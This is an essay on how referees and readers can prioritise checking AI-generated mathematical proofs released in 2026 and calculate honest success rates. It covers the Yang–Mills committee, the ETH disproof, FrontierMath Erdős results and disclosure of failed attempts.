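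This didn't satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics. In a statement the day after the October release, AHM (2026) called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also pointed out that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's opening request.

The medallists are right that a certificate of correctness doesn't produce understanding, and Nguyen's examples support them. The classification of finite simple groups became usable because people spent decades organising and explaining it. But the medallists' argument gives no reason to doubt any particular theorem.

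### Two proofs released for anyone to read

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and handled each differently. It published the mathematics result and left researchers to explain it. For the computer science result, it published the AI's output and asked a group of experts to write explanations. It gave the physics material to a committee, which would decide when to release it.

Hindustan Times describes the mathematics result as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. In a plane, such a set can have zero area. The conjecture is that the set still has the full dimension of the space around it, so it can't be as thin as a curve. Mathematicians had already proved this in up to three dimensions.

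Engadget describes the same manuscript as a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture, which is about solutions to the wave equation. The two descriptions are compatible because specialists already knew that local smoothing in every dimension would imply the Kakeya conjecture. A referee still has to distinguish the two statements, because the manuscript's argument supports local smoothing, and the Kakeya conjecture then follows using imported results.

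The computer science result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, which concerns logical formulas made up of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to ETH, there is a constant c > 0 for which no algorithm can always decide in 2^(cn) steps whether such a formula has a solution. A disproof must show that an algorithm this fast exists for every c > 0, however small.

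Running such an algorithm on examples could expose a wrong answer, but it couldn't confirm the claimed speed, because the claim covers all sufficiently large formulas. The algorithm could also be useless in practice if it is fast only for enormous formulas.

Hundreds of papers assume ETH, so the disproof would affect much more than one problem. Many of them prove that if ETH holds, a certain task has no fast algorithm. Those theorems would remain correct, but they would no longer be a reason to think the task is hard. Most computer scientists believed ETH, so a referee should demand strong evidence that it is false. The group OpenAI asked to examine the result includes the scientists who proposed ETH, who know the subject extremely well and have no obvious reason to want it refuted.

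Both manuscripts have been public since 26 October. As of the start of December, the reports on them included no independent specialist's verdict on either.

### The proof that a committee held back

Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its Millennium Prize problem has two parts. The first is to prove that a quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and obeys precise mathematical rules. The second is to prove that this quantum version has a mass gap, meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part.

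| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 September | OpenAI's models produced a prose proof |
| 16 October | OpenAI finished the Lean version |
| 26 October | OpenAI announced the result, and five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they assessed it |
| 3 November | The committee was comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones |
| 10 November | The committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean |
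| 25 November | The committee released all the remaining material, including the prose proof |

The first two dates come from OpenAI's announcement, which Peter Woit of Columbia University quotes in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026).

The committee took only 15 days because it did not referee the 1,147 pages. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they concentrated on whether the formal definitions and statements matched what physicists and mathematicians mean by them. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they say "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

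Comparing the statements turned out to be necessary. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake, because a statement that claims too little may still be true, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. If a statement is false because it claims too much, no valid proof of it exists. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, which fails for 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

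Before anyone outside could see the proof, a commenter on Woit's blog had explained that a complicated construction might accidentally produce a free theory, in which particles never affect one another. Physicists say that a quantum field theory exists when they find something that satisfies a list of axioms, and a free theory can satisfy them too. A proof only that the axioms hold would therefore not reveal whether the theory was free.

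Woit thinks the result still falls short of the official problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage in which Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who wrote the problem statement, exclude "weak existence". Weak existence means obtaining a theory as a limit of approximations by a compactness argument, without using other techniques to establish the limit's properties.

A compactness argument can prove that a limit exists without identifying it. For example, every number in the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … lies between −1 and 1, so a standard compactness theorem guarantees that we can pick out infinitely many terms that approach a limit. The limit is 1 if we pick the odd-numbered terms and −1 if we pick the even-numbered ones, so we would need another argument to prove that the limit we have is positive.

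Jaffe and Witten allow a compactness argument if the author also proves properties of the limit "such as the existence of a mass gap and the axioms". Woit says that OpenAI has not established the mass gap or anything comparable. The dispute therefore depends on whether the properties covered by the committee's stronger tests are enough. Jaffe was one of the five people who applied those tests, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Both facts are good evidence that the result matters, but neither directly answers Woit's objection. A short explanation of which tests meet the condition in the problem statement would help more than further endorsements.

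The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work on which the construction rests. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

The committee held the material back mainly because it thought an important claim should come with an account of what the claim does and doesn't establish. It compared the delay to the few days that arXiv's moderators hold a new paper. The advisory group had called for immediate release. A reader of Woit's blog objected that arXiv doesn't publish extraordinary titles and abstracts while hiding the papers, which is close to what happened here. The delay had some value, because the committee found a weakness in the formal theorem. But outsiders couldn't test a claim that newspapers were already reporting. A short delay is easier to defend if the lab also delays its announcement.

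Secrecy was achieving little by the time the committee relented. According to Woit, other groups had used AI agents to write their own prose versions within hours of the Lean code's release.

At the start of December, the committee accepted the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory based on the Lean proof. Woit disputed that this solved the first half of the prize problem, and the mass gap remained open. The written proof was public but had not been fully reviewed by independent mathematicians. The manuscript also makes claims about the theory of quarks and about a larger theory that OpenAI presented as completing the Standard Model of particle physics. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes the committee's assessments of these two claims as highly incomplete. He also objects that the larger theory includes no Higgs field, which the Standard Model requires. A verdict on the pure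 theory should therefore not be extended to the other two claims.

### An order for checking

These cases suggest five questions for deciding what to check first:

1. Importance: how many other results, or people, would rely on this one?
2. Formal certificate: is there a Lean proof, and does it state the main theorem?
3. Length: how much does a person have to read before giving a useful verdict?
4. Dependence: does the proof rely on other new papers that nobody has checked?
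5. Specialists: who could read it, and are they willing?

Importance comes first because it determines how much harm an undetected error would do. The ETH disproof ranks high because so many papers assume the hypothesis. Importance can also change quickly. If Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November is correct, the zeta function paper's bound of 7/8 follows immediately, because the hypothesis puts the real part of the relevant zeros at 1/2. The paper also proves its bound for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The Riemann Hypothesis for the zeta function alone doesn't cover these, so they are now the better reason to check the paper.

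A formal certificate reduces the work but doesn't remove it. Referees should read the formal statement before deciding to postpone a paper, since that statement may be only a corollary. Summary lists can hide this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 188 of the manuscripts by field and puts a Lean badge on each family that has a formalization. The list is very useful for finding specialists, but a badged family may contain several papers, so a referee has to find out which of them the code covers.

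When a good certificate exists, the number of pages matters less than the amount of code a person must read to understand the statement. For the zeta function, that is nine lines. For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library.

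Running the check can also be difficult. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem. He made no claims about the code until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Among equally important proofs without a certificate, the short ones should usually be checked first. Counterexamples may be even quicker to check, and 78 of the 372 families are of this type. One paper in the release claims that at least six colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. If the paper lists a finite set of points that already needs six colours, a computer can check that set without relying on the rest of the paper.

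Dependence between papers can reverse the order in which to check them. One 62-page paper by OpenAI's model contains a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues reported that the proof relies on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about a modularity conjecture, and that nobody had yet confirmed either. If each of the three papers has an independent 80% chance of being correct, the chance that the result has a complete proof is 51%. A referee who reads the 62 pages first and finds no mistake raises that only to 64%. It may be better to start with whichever of the other two papers looks weaker, because if it contains an error, the referee could skip the rest. The three withdrawn papers are another reason to trace such connections as soon as an error appears.

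Which papers get read often depends on which specialists are available. A referee who is free should read the most important paper they can competently judge, even if it isn't at the top of the list. The organisers of a check should try to recruit people for important results that nobody has chosen, and record that these remain unread. Otherwise an important paper in a small field may look as reliable as a famous one that a hundred people have examined.

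### What a provisional verdict should state

Readers will use some results before anyone finishes checking them, so a referee may have to publish a verdict on part of the work. The words "verified" and "unverified" are too vague for this. The entry needs to identify the version and date, the exact claim, the parts that somebody has checked, who did so, any unchecked papers on which the result relies, and any known objections. It should also say what would change the verdict. For OpenAI's main Yang–Mills claim, an entry at the start of December could read:

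| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Lean code published in November; manuscript released on 25 November |
| Claim | Pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions; no claim about the mass gap |
| Formal proof | Accepted by the five-member committee after it added stronger tests |
| Written proof | Public; no complete independent review |
| Credit | Inadequate, according to the committee |
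| Open objection | Woit argues that the official problem excludes this kind of existence proof |
| What would change the verdict | A fault in the formal definitions, or an explanation of how the tests meet the official condition |

An entry like this takes perhaps an hour to write once the checking is done, and the next referee can start with the written proof instead of repeating the committee's work. The date matters because a later version may repair one fault and introduce another. If a referee has looked at a paper only briefly, the entry should record how long they spent. Three experts accepted Aletheia A's answer to Problem 8 of First Proof after a quick look, and DeepMind later had to reverse that verdict.

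## Counting successes: attempts, selection and missing failures

Even if referees approve every proof on a list, the list doesn't show how often the AI system succeeds. Suppose one company publishes ten correct proofs after trying 12 problems, and another publishes ten after trying 4,000. The two lists look equally impressive, but the success rates are 83% and 0.25%. To calculate a success rate, a reader needs the denominator, which is the total number of problems tried or attempts made.

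Companies often leave out how many problems a model attempted. In August 2026, OpenAI described its ten Astra results as "a selection", which leaves open how many other problems the model had tried. Terence Tao said of such evidence that "successes are announced and failures are not" in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes.

### Where the failures go

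Failures can drop out at five stages before anyone sees a list of results:

| Stage | What drops out |
|---|---|
| Choice of problems | Problems that the developers expected the system to fail, or that it failed in a trial |
| Repeated attempts | Failed runs on a problem that another run solved |
| Filtering by a model | Answers that an AI checker rejected, including any correct ones |
| Checking by people | Answers with errors, and answers to the wrong question |
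| Decision to publish | Unsolved problems, and correct results that seemed too minor |

The success rate depends on the stage at which one starts counting. In the DeepMind study of 700 Erdős problems, 13 answers were correct as intended. That is 1.9% of all the problems, 6.1% of the 212 answers that the AI verifier kept, and 48% of the 27 left after the first human check.

Repeated attempts can change a success rate just as much. If a system has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A company that reports only the successful run makes it look as though one attempt was enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a small example. GPT-5 Pro, now an old model, solved six of 48 final-answer problems in each of two runs (13%), but not all the same ones, so it solved eight in total (17%).

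### Four thousand problems and 372 families

OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model for its October release, according to The Free Press Journal, which cites the company's repository. The 372 families of results are 9.3% of that number. Leech and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that 63% of the families are full solutions, which makes about 234 families, or 5.9% of the problems. The two counts and the 63% all come from OpenAI, and the 4,000 is a round number. If the true figure were between 3,500 and 4,500, the 9.3% could be anywhere from 8.3% to 10.6%.

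A more serious difficulty is that Leech and colleagues count each family as one problem, although a family can also include consequences of its main result. If the model received some of those consequences as separate problems, it solved more of the 4,000 problems than there are families. The 9.3% may also be too low because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

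The rate would be lower if some of the proofs turned out to be wrong, or if it excluded the few results, including the one on the Riemann zeta function, that OpenAI obtained outside its usual procedure. Those few hardly affect the total. The definition of a solution matters more, because another 27% of the families, about 100, solve only special cases. It is therefore reasonable to say that OpenAI published a claimed full solution for roughly one in 17 of the problems it tried, but not that the model has a 5.9% success rate.

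According to Techno-Science, about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization. Multiplying 9.3% by 42% would give a 3.9% rate of formally verified results, but this assumes that each family has exactly one main result and the Lean code always proves it. Kevin Buzzard found that the code sometimes doesn't prove the main result.

Leech and colleagues compare the October rate with 45% "from their earlier announcement". They link this number to a post by the mathematician Elliot Glazer but don't say what it is a percentage of. The figure may refer to OpenAI's September claim to have resolved more than 100 open problems. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that this took less than a month of training. If 100 solutions were 45% of the problems tried, the total was about 220.

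Both rates could then be accurate. If those 220 problems were part of the later 4,000 and their 100 solutions correspond to 100 of the 372 families, the other 3,780 problems produced 272 families, a rate of 7.2%. OpenAI might have started with problems that suited the model. It might also have counted partial solutions differently or allowed more attempts in September. The drop from 45% to 9.3% is therefore no evidence that the model got worse, and readers can't treat the 45% as a success rate until somebody states its denominator.

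### Sixty-eight conjectures and a fixed budget

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom fixed the set of conjectures before running any model. Bloom chose 68 from the 652 problems then open on his website, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, without human guidance and with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. An attempt counted as a success only if it produced a proof or disproof in Lean that passed Comparator.

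Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the software around it, and the total rose to five:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Result in the official run |
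|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Solved |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Solved |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Solved, but over budget |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | Not solved |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | Not solved |

The budget explains the gap between two and five, since every success on the other three conjectures cost more than $300. Conjecture 1, which dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, came close to counting. Epoch AI measured spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Astra disproved the conjecture in the official run, but this cost $405 at its real prices, so Epoch AI didn't count it.

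Two out of 68 is an estimate of the success rate for a single $300 attempt, while five out of 68 is a minimum for what the same model can solve with more money and more attempts. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, between two and five at each, and none succeeded. A few failures don't show that a conjecture is out of reach, because if Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving it on each attempt, it will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

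The extra solutions were expensive. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts, or more than $44,000 for each conjecture that Astra resolved. It puts the cost of the official run at roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, which corresponds to 68 attempts at $300 each. But at Astra's actual prices, attempts that used up their budget cost $545 to $572 each, so the official run probably cost about $37,000.

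Leaving out the failures makes solutions look much cheaper. The two that counted in the official run cost $218 and $247, so someone who heard only about those would think that solving a hard Erdős problem costs about $230. OpenAI's figure of about $2,000 for all ten of its August results could mislead readers in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) that one also has to include the cost of any failed attempts.

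Even on this benchmark, the number of successes depends on what is counted, because its 68 conjectures cover only 65 numbered problems. One problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is 5 would settle all three, while a proof that five colours are not enough, which OpenAI claimed in October, would settle only one. Seven of the problems are about Sidon sets, in which all sums of two members are different, and Bloom admits that a single new insight might answer all seven.

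An earlier study by Tsoukalas and colleagues shows how much a success count can depend on whether one counts statements or problems. Their system tried to prove or disprove all 353 Erdős statements then available in Lean, and resolved nine. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, these nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

The 3% also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 9.3%. OpenAI accepted proofs in prose, while Epoch AI's models had to write theirs in Lean, which can take much more work. The prose proof that refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture is 18 pages, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a proof of a deep theorem that the prose version could cite. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it couldn't formalize within the budget.

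### When selection lowers a score

Companies that publish only successes make their systems look better, but selection can also make systems look worse, as when the organisers of a test remove easy problems. Suppose a weak model can solve 40 of 100 candidate problems, and a strong model can solve those 40 and 30 others. If the organisers discard the 40 that the weak model solves, the strong model solves 30 of the remaining 60, so its success rate falls from 70% to 50%. The weak model's rate falls from 40% to zero.

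Abouzaid and colleagues report that, in late April 2026, the people who wrote problems for First Proof's second batch tried them on versions of ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The models solved none of the ten problems that First Proof went on to use. The organisers wanted to exclude any problem that a standard approach or a nearby published proof would settle, so the scores measure performance on problems that good public models had already failed to solve. A mathematician who asks about an ordinary lemma may well have a better chance of getting a correct proof.

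The screening probably had a modest direct effect, because it removed only two candidates. If ProofCouncil had solved both, its score would have been 8 out of 12 (67%) instead of 6 out of 10 (60%).

The screening may have affected the comparison between systems more than the overall success rate. Momus, the Princeton harness, used Gemini 3.1 Pro as its base model, which had already failed all ten problems. The other three systems relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the authors could not test under the privacy terms they required. The problems were therefore selected partly because Momus's own base model had failed them. This doesn't excuse Momus's one pass out of ten, since it had 24 hours instead of 30 minutes, but it is another reason, besides its technical faults, not to treat its score as a measure of the harness.

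### When pooling raises one

Seven of the ten problems in that batch received a passing solution from at least one system, but the best single system passed only six. The seventh was Problem 6, for which ProofCouncil submitted nothing because of a technical fault. Pooling the results added only one problem because the systems mostly solved the same ones. Pooling added more in the first batch, where the systems overlapped less and OpenAI's five remaining claims and DeepMind's six covered eight problems between them.

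A pooled total also leaves out the work of finding the correct proofs. Someone who ran all four systems on the second batch would have had 39 solutions to read, 22 of which did not pass. "Seven out of ten" is what that person could get after grading them all, so it is a poor guide for someone who plans to use one system and read one answer.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* calls a total of this kind "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Its total combined 32 runs of GPT-5 with dozens of runs of other models to estimate which problems at least one system could solve at the time. Pooling is sensible here because the question is about the problems, not one model.

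By 29 October, the web page for the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark listed 17 of its 68 conjectures (25%) as solved since August. This count covers the official runs, Epoch AI's extra attempts and solutions by anyone else, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The number of people and systems that tried the conjectures is unknown, so the 25% is not a success rate for any of them.

### Human help and unreleased models

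A person can raise a system's score without supplying any mathematics, by suggesting another attempt or picking the best of several answers. OpenAI's staff did both when they tried First Proof's first batch in February. The Sociable quotes Jakub Pachocki, who called the effort a "side-sprint" completed in a week and admitted that "the methodology we employed leaves a lot to be desired". Readers can't calculate how many answers the model would have got right without the staff's choices.

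According to Engadget, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper in the October release came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This describes the finished papers, not the number of attempts. If OpenAI had given each of the 4,000 problems to ten separate agents and kept the best answer, every paper would still have come from one prompt to one agent, but OpenAI would have made 40,000 attempts.

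If OpenAI released the model, as Andrew Sutherland demands, others could test such claims by trying to replicate the results. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but gives no date, according to The Free Press Journal. The summaries it published of the model's reasoning for ten families contain no information about attempts that led to no paper.

Replication would be a better test of the success rate than of individual proofs. Suppose the model solves 200 of the 4,000 problems 90% of the time, 1,920 of them 10% of the time, and the rest never. One attempt at each problem would give 180 + 192 = 372 solutions on average. A second attempt at those 372 problems would solve only about 181 of them, even if the company had reported its results honestly.

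If the company had instead run the model on the whole list twice and kept every success, it would have about 563 solutions, or 14%. Outsiders who made one attempt per problem would solve about 9%, and the difference would reveal the extra attempts. They would need to test the whole list or a random sample, because the solved problems include many on which the model was lucky.

The published solutions now make such a test harder. A model that can search the web could find OpenAI's proofs, and a later version may have learned them in training. Anyone repeating the test would therefore need the original version without internet access. They could also use new problems. Epoch AI plans to drop conjectures that somebody solved before a model's training data ends, then compare all models on the rest.

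A company can let outsiders test a model that the public can't use. Epoch AI, for example, ran its benchmark on Astra before OpenAI released it. Such testing would answer most of Sutherland's objection if the outsiders chose the problems, ran the model themselves and published every result.

### What a report has to disclose

To calculate a success rate, a reader needs at least the following information. The last column shows what OpenAI disclosed about its October release:

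| Information | *FrontierMath Erdős*, official run | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | All 68 listed | About 4,000 |
| How they were chosen | By Bloom, for interest and difficulty, before the run | For an internal evaluation |
| Attempts per problem | One | One prompt to one agent for nearly every published paper |
| Limit on each attempt | $300 and 72 hours | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
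| What counts as solved | A Lean proof or disproof of the exact statement | Full solutions and special cases, some checked in Lean |
| Results left out | None; one solution reported but not counted | Those that OpenAI did not judge significant enough |
| Human help | None during an attempt | Editing of the zeta function paper, for readability |
| Model | Named, with later access for the public | Unnamed and unreleased |

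The report should use the same unit for successes and attempts, and state how it treats technical faults. ProofCouncil's six passes in the second batch are 60% of the ten problems but 67% of the nine answers it submitted. The report should also list separately any partial solutions, successes outside the standard procedure, and problems that the organisers dropped after a trial.

A company that doesn't want to reveal which open problems it is working on could publish an encrypted list of them before the run and the key afterwards, as First Proof did with its answers in February. Readers could then confirm that nobody had removed the failures.
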